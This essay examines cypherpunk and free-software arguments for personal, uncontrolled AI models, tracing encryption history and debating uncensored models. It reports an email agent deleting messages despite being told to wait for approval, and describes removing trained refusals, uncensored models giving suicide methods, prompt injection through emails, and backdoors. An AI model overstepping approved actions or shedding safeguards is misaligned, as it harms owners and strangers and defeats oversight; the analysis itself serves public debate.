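# Cypherpunk and decentralist arguments for personal, uncontrolled AI models

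## What the argument says

Some programmers hold that people should own the AI models they use, run them on their own computers and decide for themselves what the models may do. The view draws on two older movements. The cypherpunks, who came together in 1992, sought privacy and freedom from the state by writing and spreading cryptographic software. The free-software movement wants programs that users may run for any purpose, study, change and share. Carried over to AI, the argument is a chain of four claims:

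1. AI will give power to whoever controls it.
2. Companies and states will abuse that power.
3. A model on a person's own machine escapes them.
4. So developers should build such models.

Few writers set out the whole chain, though Artem X does so in *Why You Need to Become a Neuro-Punk Right Now*, a short pseudonymous essay of June 2026. Most take up only one or two links, for differing reasons. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, cares most about privacy. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he fears that people will give the details of their whole lives to AI on company servers just when encrypted messaging has become normal. In bitcoin circles, the post *running models locally = running your own node* applies the old slogan "not your keys not your coins" to AI. The slogan means that people who leave their coins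 with an exchange do not really own them. John Dickerson, who runs the open-source company Mozilla.ai, worries about dependence and warns in the company's *Sovereign AI* (2026) that providers can cut off access to a model, and sometimes do. Henry makes a milder case in *The Personal AI Manifesto*, asking for an AI free of conflicts of interest and wanting local models mainly as a failsafe.

The opponents, mostly people concerned with AI safety, accept the first claim and much of the second. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that freely downloadable models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that his company had never asked for a ban on the category. His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. The disagreement starts with the third claim.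 The fourth follows from it only with an unlisted premise, that the harm people do with such models, or that the models cause by malfunctioning, will be smaller than the abuse they prevent.

A much larger group defends downloadable models on other grounds. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Like the programmers, the signatories invoke the open-source pioneers of the 1980s. But their letter is about American industrial strength, and as companies themselves they are unlikely to argue that companies will abuse AI.

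### What a model is and where it runs

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of small calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train the network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. For a language model, the examples are passages of text and the task is to predict what comes next. This first round of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

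Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Running a small model takes very little computing power compared with training. Buterin runs Qwen3.5 35B, a model with 35 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a laptop.

Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training on chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to train it to refuse certain requests, by rewarding outputs that people judge good and penalising those they judge harmful. These refusals are patterns in the weights, so someone who has the weights can remove them with more fine-tuning. Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. A company runs them on its own servers, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights. A model's safeguards consist of trained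 refusals, filters and the monitoring of users.

When an assistant reads and answers its owner's email, the model usually runs on a company's server. A program on the owner's computer fetches a message, sends the text to the server with an instruction ("summarise this", "draft a reply") and receives the result. The company therefore handles the text of the mail. It can also filter requests, replace the model with a new version overnight, or close the account.

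A government can also order a provider to restrict access to its models. In early June 2026, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, the American government told Anthropic to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule across a shared cloud service, according to The Next Web, so it switched both models off worldwide. An email assistant that relied on either model would have stopped working that day, even for Americans.

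The assistant can instead run on a laptop. The owner downloads a model's weights and starts a program that loads them and waits for requests at an address inside the machine. This is called local inference, where "inference" means running a model after it has been trained. Buterin found that software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's hosted models can generally send its requests to such an address instead, so the email program needs little change. His own assistant reads his email and his messages on Signal, an encrypted chat service. He has put a small program with fixed rules between the model and these accounts. It lets the model read messages and write to Buterin, but holds any message to someone else until he confirms it by hand.

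The laptop owner has downloaded an open-weight model, which comes with less than an open-source one. Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. Some also attach conditions, such as the restrictive licence on Meta's Llama models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, asks AI developers to release the training software and whatever training data they can legally share. InfoQ (2024) summarises the data rule more loosely, as requiring enough detail about where the data came from and how the developer selected and labelled it.

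A programmer can read source code to learn what a program will do, but nobody can read a model's 35 billion numbers that way. Buterin therefore lists among his worries backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody has deliberately trained into a model and that stay hidden until a certain trigger sets them off. Because he runs the model on his laptop, he doesn't depend on Alibaba's servers, but he still has to trust how Alibaba trained it.

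### Five senses of "uncontrolled"

People on both sides call such a model "uncontrolled", and the word can mean at least five things:

- the user holds the weights;
- nobody else sees the use;
- the user sets the refusals;
- nobody can recall the model;
- nobody, its owner included, can reliably direct it.

In most of the debate, an uncontrolled model is one that no company or state can monitor, restrict or recall. Its owner may or may not be able to control it. The email assistant on the company's server meets none of the first four descriptions. On the laptop, it meets some of them immediately and others only after more work.

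Someone who downloads a model holds its weights, so she can copy the assistant, keep an old version she likes, or fine-tune it on her own letters to make its drafts sound like her. Buckenham, a developer, considers the local user a peer of the people who trained the model, unlike a customer of a hosted service. That comparison is generous, since those people also had the data and the chips, but the user is free to alter the model. A licence may still bind her legally, though the model's developer can't enforce it by disabling the copy on her laptop.

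Having one's own copy of a model does not guarantee privacy. A model running on a laptop can read the owner's mail without sending any of it elsewhere, but if the assistant then looks up a sender on the web, the search company learns whom the owner is dealing with. To reduce such searches, Buterin keeps reference material on his own disk. He still uses a company's model for some work. When his local model repeatedly failed at a hard piece of cryptographic programming, he gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it on the first attempt. People can also run a downloaded model on a rented server, but then someone else owns the machine. Dickerson's strict rule in *Sovereign AI* is that anything that must stay private has to stay on one's own machines, along with the model that reads it.

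An assistant running on a laptop still has the refusals its developer trained into it, even when no company is monitoring its use. Buterin found this when he tested his confirmation window by asking for a scam email. The local model refused the first time and advised him to reconsider the second time. An owner who objects can fine-tune the model or download an uncensored one, which someone else has already altered so that it seldom refuses. The programmer Eric Hartford defends uncensored models on the ground that a model should obey its owner. Owners can also add restrictions. Buterin requires his own approval for outgoing mail, which is a stricter rule than many commercial products have.

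Hosted models and published weights differ most in how easily they can be recalled. A company can withdraw or repair a hosted model for every customer in one step. Bengio and colleagues write that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down published weights. This deters casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

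The last sense concerns the model's behaviour rather than who has access to it. Researchers call a model misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. An assistant can also go wrong through plain error, or because a stranger has hijacked it. A stranger can do this just by sending an email containing instructions, which the model may follow as if its owner had written them.

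A case from February 2026 shows how little owning the machine helps here. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a model carry out tasks on its own. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting emails, and she had to run to her Mac mini because she could not stop it from her phone. TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete. According to the database, Yue's own explanation was that her inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the session, and the instruction to wait was lost.

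That failure does not count against local models in particular, since OpenClaw can also work with a hosted model, which would have lost the same instruction. A rule outside the model would probably have saved the emails. Yue's order to wait was part of the text the model was processing, whereas Buterin's rule is a separate program that the model cannot bypass, at least as long as the program has no bugs and he reads what he approves. An owner can thus limit what an unreliable assistant does without being able to make it reliable. But setting up such a program takes skill, and the precaution applies only to owners who choose to install it.

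Advocates want different combinations of the first four things on the list. *running models locally = running your own node* argues for having the weights, no logs and no content policy. Henry mainly wants an assistant that keeps working whatever a provider or a government decides. Buterin wants possession and privacy, and sets the limits on his assistant himself. None of them is asking for a model that disobeys orders, for example by deleting mail.

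Critics fear the fourth and the fifth, especially in combination. If a hosted assistant starts to misdirect mail, the company can see the complaints and fix the fault for everyone, but in a published model the fault remains in every copy whose owner does nothing. Misdirected email is a nuisance, but Anthropic's Amodei is concerned about published models capable enough to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, where guardrails are hard to apply, nobody can monitor the use, and withdrawal is impossible. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, raises a similar concern about models that nobody can contain after release, though it rejects a simple choice between open and closed.

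A published model cannot be recalled, which attracts some advocates and alarms the critics. The laptop owner's assistant would therefore have kept running through the June shutdown, but a model would also stay in circulation after everyone, including its makers, regretted publishing it.

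## The cypherpunks and the fight over encryption

In the 1990s, the cypherpunks built a political strategy on the fact that nobody can recall a program, or an AI model, once it is published. They wanted ordinary people to have strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of history, governments and armies had kept encryption to themselves. Some of the programmers who now argue for personal AI models treat the fight over encryption as their own history, and as evidence that people who publish software can beat a government that wants to control it.

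### Two manifestos

Timothy May, who had retired from Intel, wrote the older of the movement's two founding texts, *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988). He handed it out at a cryptography conference that year and read it aloud at the cypherpunks' founding meeting in September 1992. Its opening line, about a specter haunting the modern world, copies the *Communist Manifesto*. May later wrote in *Cyphernomicon* that he meant this ironically.

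Timothy May predicted that cryptography would soon let two people talk, trade and sign contracts without learning each other's names. Governments would be unable to tax or regulate deals they couldn't see, and would find it harder to keep their own secrets. He thought the theory had existed for a decade, and that ten more years of faster computers and networks would make the result "essentially unstoppable".

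He expected the state to resist, citing national security, drug dealers, tax evaders, and the fear that society would fall apart. Officials soon added terrorists to that list. When the government later defended its encryption rules in court, a State Department official testified that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their messages. Advocates of uncontrolled models now make the same argument about AI safety, saying that officials cite bioweapons and cyberattacks to justify control they would want anyway.

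This argument is weaker than it sounds. Governments would talk about criminals whether they wanted a pretext or faced a real danger, so their doing so is little evidence either way. May himself wrote that "many of these concerns will be valid", and he forecast a trade in national secrets and stolen goods, and even markets for assassination and extortion. He thought the technology would spread regardless, and he welcomed that. Anyone who cites his prediction should also acknowledge that he considered many of the concerns valid.

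The second text, *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (Hughes, 1993), is gentler. Hughes defined privacy as the power to choose what one reveals, and to whom. A customer who pays cash for a magazine has this power because the clerk doesn't need to know who she is. Hughes did not expect governments or companies to grant privacy out of kindness, since they gain by passing on what they know about people. People would have to defend it themselves, with encryption, anonymous mail forwarding, digital signatures and electronic money. The movement's motto, "Cypherpunks write code," reflected the need for someone to write this software.

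The motto reflects a political theory that writing code protects people more reliably than petitioning officials. Even if officials agree to hold back, their successors can reverse the decision, while an encryption program protects its user whatever officials decide. Once its author publishes the program, other people copy it, and a government that wants to eliminate it has to find every copy, including those abroad, where its laws don't apply. May (1993) wrote that a successful crackdown would require a ban on unapproved encryption, inspection of all network traffic on demand, and an end to the internet as people then knew it. He didn't believe that a government could go so far.

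May was writing to the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists, and he invited them to join the cypherpunks' list. He warned them that not everyone there shared his anarchism. Many only wanted privacy, and others wanted to take power away from multinational corporations. Supporters of personal AI are a similarly mixed group.

### PGP and the export investigation

In 1991 the United States Senate was considering a crime bill with a non-binding clause saying that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could read encrypted messages when the law allowed. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had written PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypted email on a home computer. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, he says this bill is why he gave the program away that June, before Congress could act. Each PGP user has a pair of keys. She publishes one, which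 anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps the other private, since only that key can decrypt the message. Strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret.

Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments while writing PGP, he recalled in *PGP Marks 10 Year Anniversary* (2001). One friend posted the program to Peacenet, a network for political activists. Another posted it to a discussion group on Usenet, an early system of public message boards, with the tag "US only". Zimmermann had asked for the tag because he believed it controlled where the posting went, but it was only a label, and the program spread abroad. Fifteen months later, volunteers from several countries had helped him produce a much better version that ran on most computers, in about ten languages.

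American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Customs officials took an interest soon after the second version came out, and prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. In January 1996 they closed the case without charging anyone or giving a reason. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), guessed that the government might have feared a court would rule that posting software on an American site is not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. He also warned that exporting encryption was still illegal. The prosecutor told the press not to read anything into the decision, in remarks that McCullagh (1996) forwarded to the cypherpunks' list.

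The Clinton administration dropped most of the export controls around the end of 1999. Zimmermann believes PGP's popularity helped by making a ban harder to impose, though he also credits years of public protest and pressure from industry. PGP came with its source code. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) recalls a retired official of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, telling him that the agency had worried most that people would learn from the code how to build such software themselves.

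### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, during the investigation, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow. Everyone could have strong encryption, but the government would keep a key. The NSA had developed the Clipper chip for secure telephones and fax machines. Two phones encrypt a call with a session key, a number used for that call alone. With Clipper, each phone would also send a copy of the session key, encrypted with a key known to the government. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that a wiretapper with that key could unlock the copy and then decrypt the call, however strong the encryption was.

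The scheme depended on users being unable to strip out the government's copy of the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze tested prototypes and found ways to do it. In one, the sender leaves the copy out and the receiver gives his device a copy it generated itself, which passes the device's check. Two criminals could then use the government's own strong encryption without fear of a wiretap. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *A history of backdoors* (2015) that most of the design was secret, so buyers had to take its security on trust, and one public failure was enough to damage that trust.

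Clipper was also voluntary, so anyone with something to hide could use PGP instead, a problem that better engineering would not have fixed. Zimmermann predicted that the government would have to outlaw the alternatives. The FBI thought so too, according to internal documents that the privacy organisation EPIC obtained under freedom-of-information law and included in *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*. In 1994 the FBI's director said that he would seek legislation if other encryption blocked the bureau's wiretaps.

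He did not get it. The computer industry opposed Clipper almost unanimously, and the administration moved on to a software version of key escrow, which also failed. Nobody knows for certain why the government gave up. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was industry's warning that escrow would hold back American technology companies in world markets.

If that is right, the companies did more to defeat Clipper than the cypherpunks' code did. May had recommended fighting the chip with lawsuits, denunciations by industry groups and "Big Brother Inside" stickers, as well as rival products. Advocates of open models also have corporate allies, such as the signatories of Microsoft's letter. But the industry is less united this time, because companies that sell access to hosted models compete with models that anyone can download.

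### Bernstein v. Department of Justice

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it in any form, even as an academic paper. "Export" included posting it where foreigners could download it. Later rules generally exempted source code printed on paper but restricted the same code on a floppy disk.

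Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (May 1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with him. They noted that people write source code in a language meant for other people to read, and that a computer can't use it until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that run the machine. Cryptographers use source code to explain their methods precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so the judges concluded that it is a form of expression.

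The export rules therefore required a scientist to get permission before publishing. American courts call this a prior restraint and very rarely allow it. The rules gave officials no real standard for refusing permission, set no time limit once an application reached the president, and provided no review by a court. The government replied that it cared only about what the code did, not about the ideas in it. The majority answered that speech keeps its protection even when it also has a function.

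The two judges in the majority stressed that their ruling was narrow. They wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and they took no position on object code. The dissenting judge thought that even source code was mostly a tool. He argued that few people who download encryption software want to discuss it, and that they want the "lockbox" it puts around a message. One of the majority judges found merit in this argument and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

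The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit decided to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. Before they could meet, the government changed the rules. A provision of January 2000 let publicly available source code be exported without a licence, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Bernstein challenged the new rules as well, and a government lawyer told the court that officials would not enforce several parts of them. In 2003 the judge dismissed the suit without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, according to Bernstein's press release *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). Some later accounts say the case was settled, but a news report by McCullagh (2003) also describes a dismissal.

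People often cite the case to support the slogan "code is speech", though the opinion has no legal force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeal court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) the Second Circuit held that it also protects a program that unlocks DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing the program.

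The cypherpunks got most of what they wanted, though Zimmermann never had a trial and Bernstein ended up with a promise from a government lawyer. Benet (2025), in *How to be cypherpunk*, simplifies this history when he tells an audience of Ethereum developers that the cypherpunks had to fight these battles in court and won. The fight continues, and both Benet and Zimmermann complain of new government attempts to access private messages.

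### How far a model resembles encryption software

Pineapple Proxy DAO's online collection *Undystopian Manifestos* lists May and Hughes beside a "#FreeAI Manifesto" of 2018, which demands that nobody censor or control artificial intelligences. The analogy between encryption and personal AI models is strongest for people who want to read and write in private, and weaker elsewhere. They have the same reason to run a model at home as to encrypt email, and once the weights are public, a government has as much trouble getting them back as it does with published encryption software.

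PGP protects its user, and the most harm it can do to others is to keep a secret from them. If it malfunctions, it mostly hurts the person relying on it. A criminal who encrypts his messages must still commit the crime by other means, but a model can help with the crime itself, by writing the scam email or finding the flaw in a stranger's software. A model can also do damage that nobody intended, as Summer Yue found with her inbox.

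Advocates can reply that free countries accepted encryption even though May expected it to help murderers and the government classed it as a weapon. They can add that most use of a personal model is as private as reading. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that American law already protects the right to receive ideas whatever their source, which would include a machine. The history of encryption is evidence that a society can tolerate a tool that helps some criminals, but not of how much help it can tolerate, and the two technologies may differ greatly in how much they give. The most important difference for the safety case is that encryption conceals things people can already do, while a sufficiently capable model would let them do things they otherwise couldn't.

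AI models also differ from encryption software in cost. The slogan "Cypherpunks write code" depended on individuals being able to write the software themselves. Zimmermann did, though it caused him some trouble with his mortgage. No one in his position could pay to train a leading model from scratch. Buterin's model came from Alibaba, which could decide not to publish the next one. A government that wants to prevent such models also has an easier target than May imagined. It doesn't need to inspect everyone's network traffic if it can pressure the few companies that train them.

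Advocates answer that somebody has to pay for the training only once. After publication, copies cost almost nothing, and Hughes's argument about dispersed software applies in full. Owners can also fine-tune what they have. This is a good answer for models already in circulation, but it does not provide a way to train new ones. Readers of PGP's source code could learn how to build the next version, which is what the NSA had feared. They can learn much less from a file of weights, especially when the developer keeps the training code and data private. Benet proposes raising money. He points out that good software is very expensive, and that cypherpunks have built cryptocurrency projects whose income pays for research. It is unclear whether such projects could pay for a frontier model.

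The sharpest legal difference between source code and model weights is readability. The Ninth Circuit protected source code because people write it for other people to read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights fail this test because their main use is to instruct a machine and even an expert can't read them. He borrows fellow law professor Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock, which isn't speech even though handing one over may be the best way to explain it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that an automated process, not a person, writes the weights.

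Muffett replied to Rozenshtein's article by calling it "poppycock" and predicting that people would be printing model weights on T-shirts by 2026. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages, while Buterin's model would need 35 million pages at a thousand numbers per page.

More careful advocates defend the choices and activities around a model's weights rather than the weights themselves. Barthold says that companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails, much as a newspaper does when it decides what to print. Paradis (2024) also says that laws aimed at language models raise serious free-speech questions. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants courts to protect the making, sharing and use of frontier models. He has told his own side to get past "'code is speech' copium" and look for test cases with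 better facts.

Barthold's argument fits a company better than it fits someone who removes the company's guardrails and reposts the file, though that person could say that removing them was also an editorial choice. Rozenshtein concedes that users may have a right to run models, and that a ban on sharing weights could sometimes infringe that right. Still, convincing a court that weights are speech might not be enough to protect sharing them. In *Corley*, the court accepted that the DVD program was speech but still barred the people who had shared it from distributing it.

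## Free software and the claim that a model should obey its owner

The cypherpunks wrote programs that a government could not take back. The free-software movement is older, and it opposed software companies. Richard Stallman began it in 1984 with GNU, a free operating system, because he thought whoever controls a program has power over the people who use it. Some programmers now say the same about AI models. Eric Hartford, the bluntest of them, holds that a model on his computer should do what he wants.

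### The four freedoms

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that users must have before a program counts as free:

- freedom 0, to run the program as they wish, for any purpose;
- freedom 1, to study how it works and change it;
- freedom 2, to pass on copies;
- freedom 3, to pass on their changed versions.

The list starts at zero because it once had only three entries. The GNU Project later saw that it had to state the freedom to run a program explicitly, and put it first because it is the most basic. "Free" refers to liberty, so a company may charge for free software. Freedoms 1 and 3 require the source code, which the GNU Project defines as the form of a program that people prefer for making changes.

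Free software principles don't entitle users to a program that does everything they ask. According to the GNU Project, code that arbitrarily rejects some inputs may make a program useless, but it does not take away freedom 0, because users with freedoms 1 and 3 can remove that code. By the same reasoning, a model that refuses to write a scam email can be free software, as long as its owner may retrain it. In his 2012 essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman says that programmers have no obligation to write features that lend themselves to things they disapprove of. Under free software rules, a developer could therefore leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, but could not forbid other people to put it back.

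### Computing on someone else's server

Free software gives people control over the programs they run themselves, but not over programs that run on someone else's server. In *Who does that server really serve?*, Stallman uses the term "Service as a Software Substitute", or SaaSS, for an online service that does a job the user could in principle have done with her own program. She sends her data to the server, which does the job and returns the result. His clearest example is translation. Searching the web is not SaaSS, because somebody else collected the pages, and neither is editing Wikipedia, because it is a joint project.

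He compares such services with two malicious features of ordinary software. The first is spyware, which secretly reports what a user does. A server's operator doesn't need spyware, because users have to send in their data to use the service. The second is a back door that lets a company change a program on a customer's machine without asking. A server's operator can likewise change the program it runs at any time. Both comparisons apply to the hosted email assistant.

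Stallman argues that even if an operator published its server's source code, customers still couldn't see or change what the operator's copy was doing, though skilled people could set up servers of their own. If a customer rents a server and chooses the software that runs on it, Stallman counts that machine as hers, though he admits that her data would be safer at home.

Stallman applied the argument to language models in September 2023, during a discussion among developers of the text editor Emacs. He wrote that all models on servers are SaaSS, and that SaaSS is always unjust. One objection was that some of the more powerful models need 64 gigabytes of memory or more. Stallman agreed that people might have no practical way to run such a model themselves, but said that SaaSS was still unjust. Radchenko (2023), in *Is ChatGTP SaaSS?*, then proposed a possible exception, which he called rather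 theoretical. He suggested that using ChatGPT is a little like editing Wikipedia, because OpenAI trains it on its users' conversations. The comparison seems a stretch, because someone who asks for a translation just wants the translation, and OpenAI alone decides what to do with the conversation.

Stallman is plainly right that customers of a hosted model do not control it. It is less clear that this wrongs them, at least when they understand what they are agreeing to. A person who hires an accountant also hands over her papers and cannot check every calculation. Following Stallman's rule against hosted models would also mean giving up the most capable ones. Even Buterin, who worries a great deal about company servers, sends some of his problems to Claude.

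The Emacs developers had also asked how the movement should classify a model's weights. Stallman (2023) replied that it hardly mattered whether weights were data or code. He argued that developers ought to release them under a free licence because they help control how the system behaves. He had not heard of any model that met this standard. Companies either kept the weights secret on servers or released them under licences that restricted freedom 0.

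In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded, urged Anthropic and other developers to give users their trained models, training settings and source code. According to TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026), the foundation was concerned that Anthropic's training data included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about Stallman. The foundation holds the copyright, and the book's licence requires derivative works to remain free.

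That request depends on the licence of one book, because the movement's general principles would not support it. In the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, Stallman says that someone who writes a program and keeps it private does not wrong others. Only distributed copies must carry the four freedoms. His complaint against a company with secret weights must therefore be about the service it sells. Free software principles give people a reason to avoid hosted models and build replacements, but no claim on anyone else's weights.

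### Hartford's case for uncensored models

Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, makes uncensored versions of other developers' published models. He gives his reasons in *Uncensored Models* (2023). Many open models of the time had learned to hold a conversation from examples that ChatGPT had generated, and they had picked up its refusals too. People who ran such a model at home were therefore subject to OpenAI's rules even if they were not its customers. Hartford thought these refusals reflected American popular culture, American law and a liberal political bias.

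Hartford first argues that people differ, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. Even if one correct set of values existed, he sees no reason why it should be OpenAI's. This is a good argument against letting one company set the values of every model, but it favours many sets of rules, some of which could be very strict. A reader commenting on the post asked how Hartford could recognise a biased answer without bringing in a bias of his own.

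Hartford next says that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. Novelists write about murderers and torturers, some adults enjoy erotic role play, and curious people may want to know how a bomb works, which is very different from building one. Others have added official examples, such as police officers simulating a possible terrorist attack. Hartford is right that refusals can block these uses, but a model often can't tell a novelist from someone pretending to be one. Whoever sets the refusals must therefore accept that the model will sometimes refuse real novelists and sometimes help impostors, and Hartford wants the owner to make that choice.

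The third argument is based on ownership. He writes, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares the model to his toaster, car and knife, which all do what he wants, and asks why a model on his own machine should get to decide whether to answer him.

Hartford's last argument is for what he calls composable alignment, in which users add their own rules to a model. To do that, they need to start with a model that does not already have somebody else's rules. Hartford told 404 Media, for its article *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI*, that he does not oppose alignment. He wants Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood and Disney each to have an AI with its own values, chosen by whoever provides the service. A model would then obey the person or organisation that runs it, so a customer using Disney's chatbot would be subject to Disney's rules, which is the position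 Stallman warns against.

The plan also relies on somebody adding the rules. The reporter ran Dolphin, a model Hartford had built with computing paid for by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and asked it about suicide. It gave a warning and a hotline number, but described methods when the reporter insisted. A careful service provider would have added a further safeguard, but someone running the downloaded file alone has only the safeguards they choose to install.

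Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, such as how to make bombs or methamphetamine, and he considers OpenAI's alignment pretty good for general purposes. So he accepts that it is worth making some answers harder to get, even though he believes the knowledge itself is legal. If so, uncensored models are tolerable partly because fewer people will take the trouble to run one. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2023. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report.

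The same report quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals from models. He compares AI to a search engine and says that criminals use models because models are tools. He also thinks that having so few companies decide what is acceptable creates a stifling intellectual climate. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he told NPR, the present power structure will last forever. That fear has little to do with property, since it would be just as good a reason to let people rent an unrestricted model as to let them own one.

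Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, founded Venice to offer private and uncensored AI as an online service. This suits people who object to surveillance and refusals but don't want to maintain a model at home. It would not satisfy Stallman, because Venice's customers do their computing on machines whose software someone else chooses, so they depend on the company to keep its promises and stay in business.

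### Knives, cars and agents

Hartford and Stallman both argue that the law should punish the person who does harm, and that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not control what its owner does with it. Hartford ends his post by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter. Stallman likewise points out that fraud remains a crime whatever a program's licence says.

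This arrangement works well for kitchen knives, because one person with a knife can hurt only a limited number of people and the police can often find him. Societies are stricter about cars. Hartford asked GPT-4 to write both a rebuttal and a defence of his views, and published them in a follow-up post, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. According to the rebuttal, the toaster analogy is flawed because AI can affect a whole society. The defence was that people may drive cars even though some misuse them, and that society sets rules and holds drivers to account. Hartford called his argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

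The car is an awkward example for him because drivers take tests, cars carry number plates, and manufacturers must meet safety standards. Few advocates of uncontrolled models would accept similar rules for AI. Holding people accountable also requires finding them, and a developer has no record of how its model is used on someone's laptop.

Governments usually restrict who may have explosives rather than waiting for someone to misuse them. Whether a model is more like a knife or dynamite depends on how much harm people can do with it, which the ownership argument cannot settle. The argument is strongest for weak models and for uses that affect nobody but the owner. A novelist who wants help writing a convincing villain, for example, has a good case.

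Weidmann's comparison of a model to a search engine is better than the comparison to a knife, since models and search engines both supply information. But a model also converses with its user. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre that the American government supports, told NPR that he found chatbots' ability to encourage users more worrying. He described altered models cheerfully praising the idea of making a bomb, and imagined the effect on someone with no other social contact. The problem isn't unique to uncensored models, though, because parents have also accused mainstream chatbots of encouraging their children to hurt themselves.

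The comparison is weakest when a model acts. A driver steers a car, but an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks, is given a goal and chooses the steps itself. It may send messages or delete files that its owner never mentioned. *Your digital life isn't yours* (Self, 2025), an article for the Free Software Foundation, also describes machine learning as software that "makes autonomous decisions". An agent's owner is more like a dog's owner, who may be held responsible for things he did not order.

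"Obeying" can mean never refusing or doing what the owner intended. Summer Yue's agent did not refuse her anything and still deleted mail from her inbox, so removing the model's refusals would not have prevented the deletions. Removing refusals may even make an assistant less loyal to its owner, since one that seldom refuses may also obey instructions in a stranger's email. Trained refusals are not dependable protection against such instructions either, but the slogan "it should do what I want" assumes that the software can distinguish its owner's instructions from other people's.

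Someone might object that a secretary who won't forge a signature isn't violating her employer's rights. Hartford could answer that a secretary has a conscience, whereas his model's refusals are the policy of a distant company. This seems to be his best point, and it doesn't depend on his toaster analogy. It supports letting the owner write the rules for a machine in his own house. But once the machine sends email to strangers or probes their computers, those strangers have an interest in the rules too.

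### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some developers take a middle course, publishing a model's weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025), clauses of this kind cover Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma models and many of DeepSeek's. They typically prohibit uses such as generating harmful content or using AI for malicious purposes. A French government centre that works on digital regulation says it prefers very open models with licences that rule out unethical use.

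A licence that restricts what people may use a program for violates freedom 0. Stallman argued against the idea in a 2012 essay, long before anyone applied it to chatbots. He says a ban on torture would be useless because the state enforces licences, and a state that wants to torture people will ignore them. Many private restrictions might not hold up in court, since free licences rest on copyright law, which was never a good way to control what people do with a work. If they did hold up, the result could be worse, because one developer would ban meat processing, another only pork and another only beef, and anyone who combined many programs into a system would have to check every licence before each job. He expects that most users would give up and buy proprietary systems instead.

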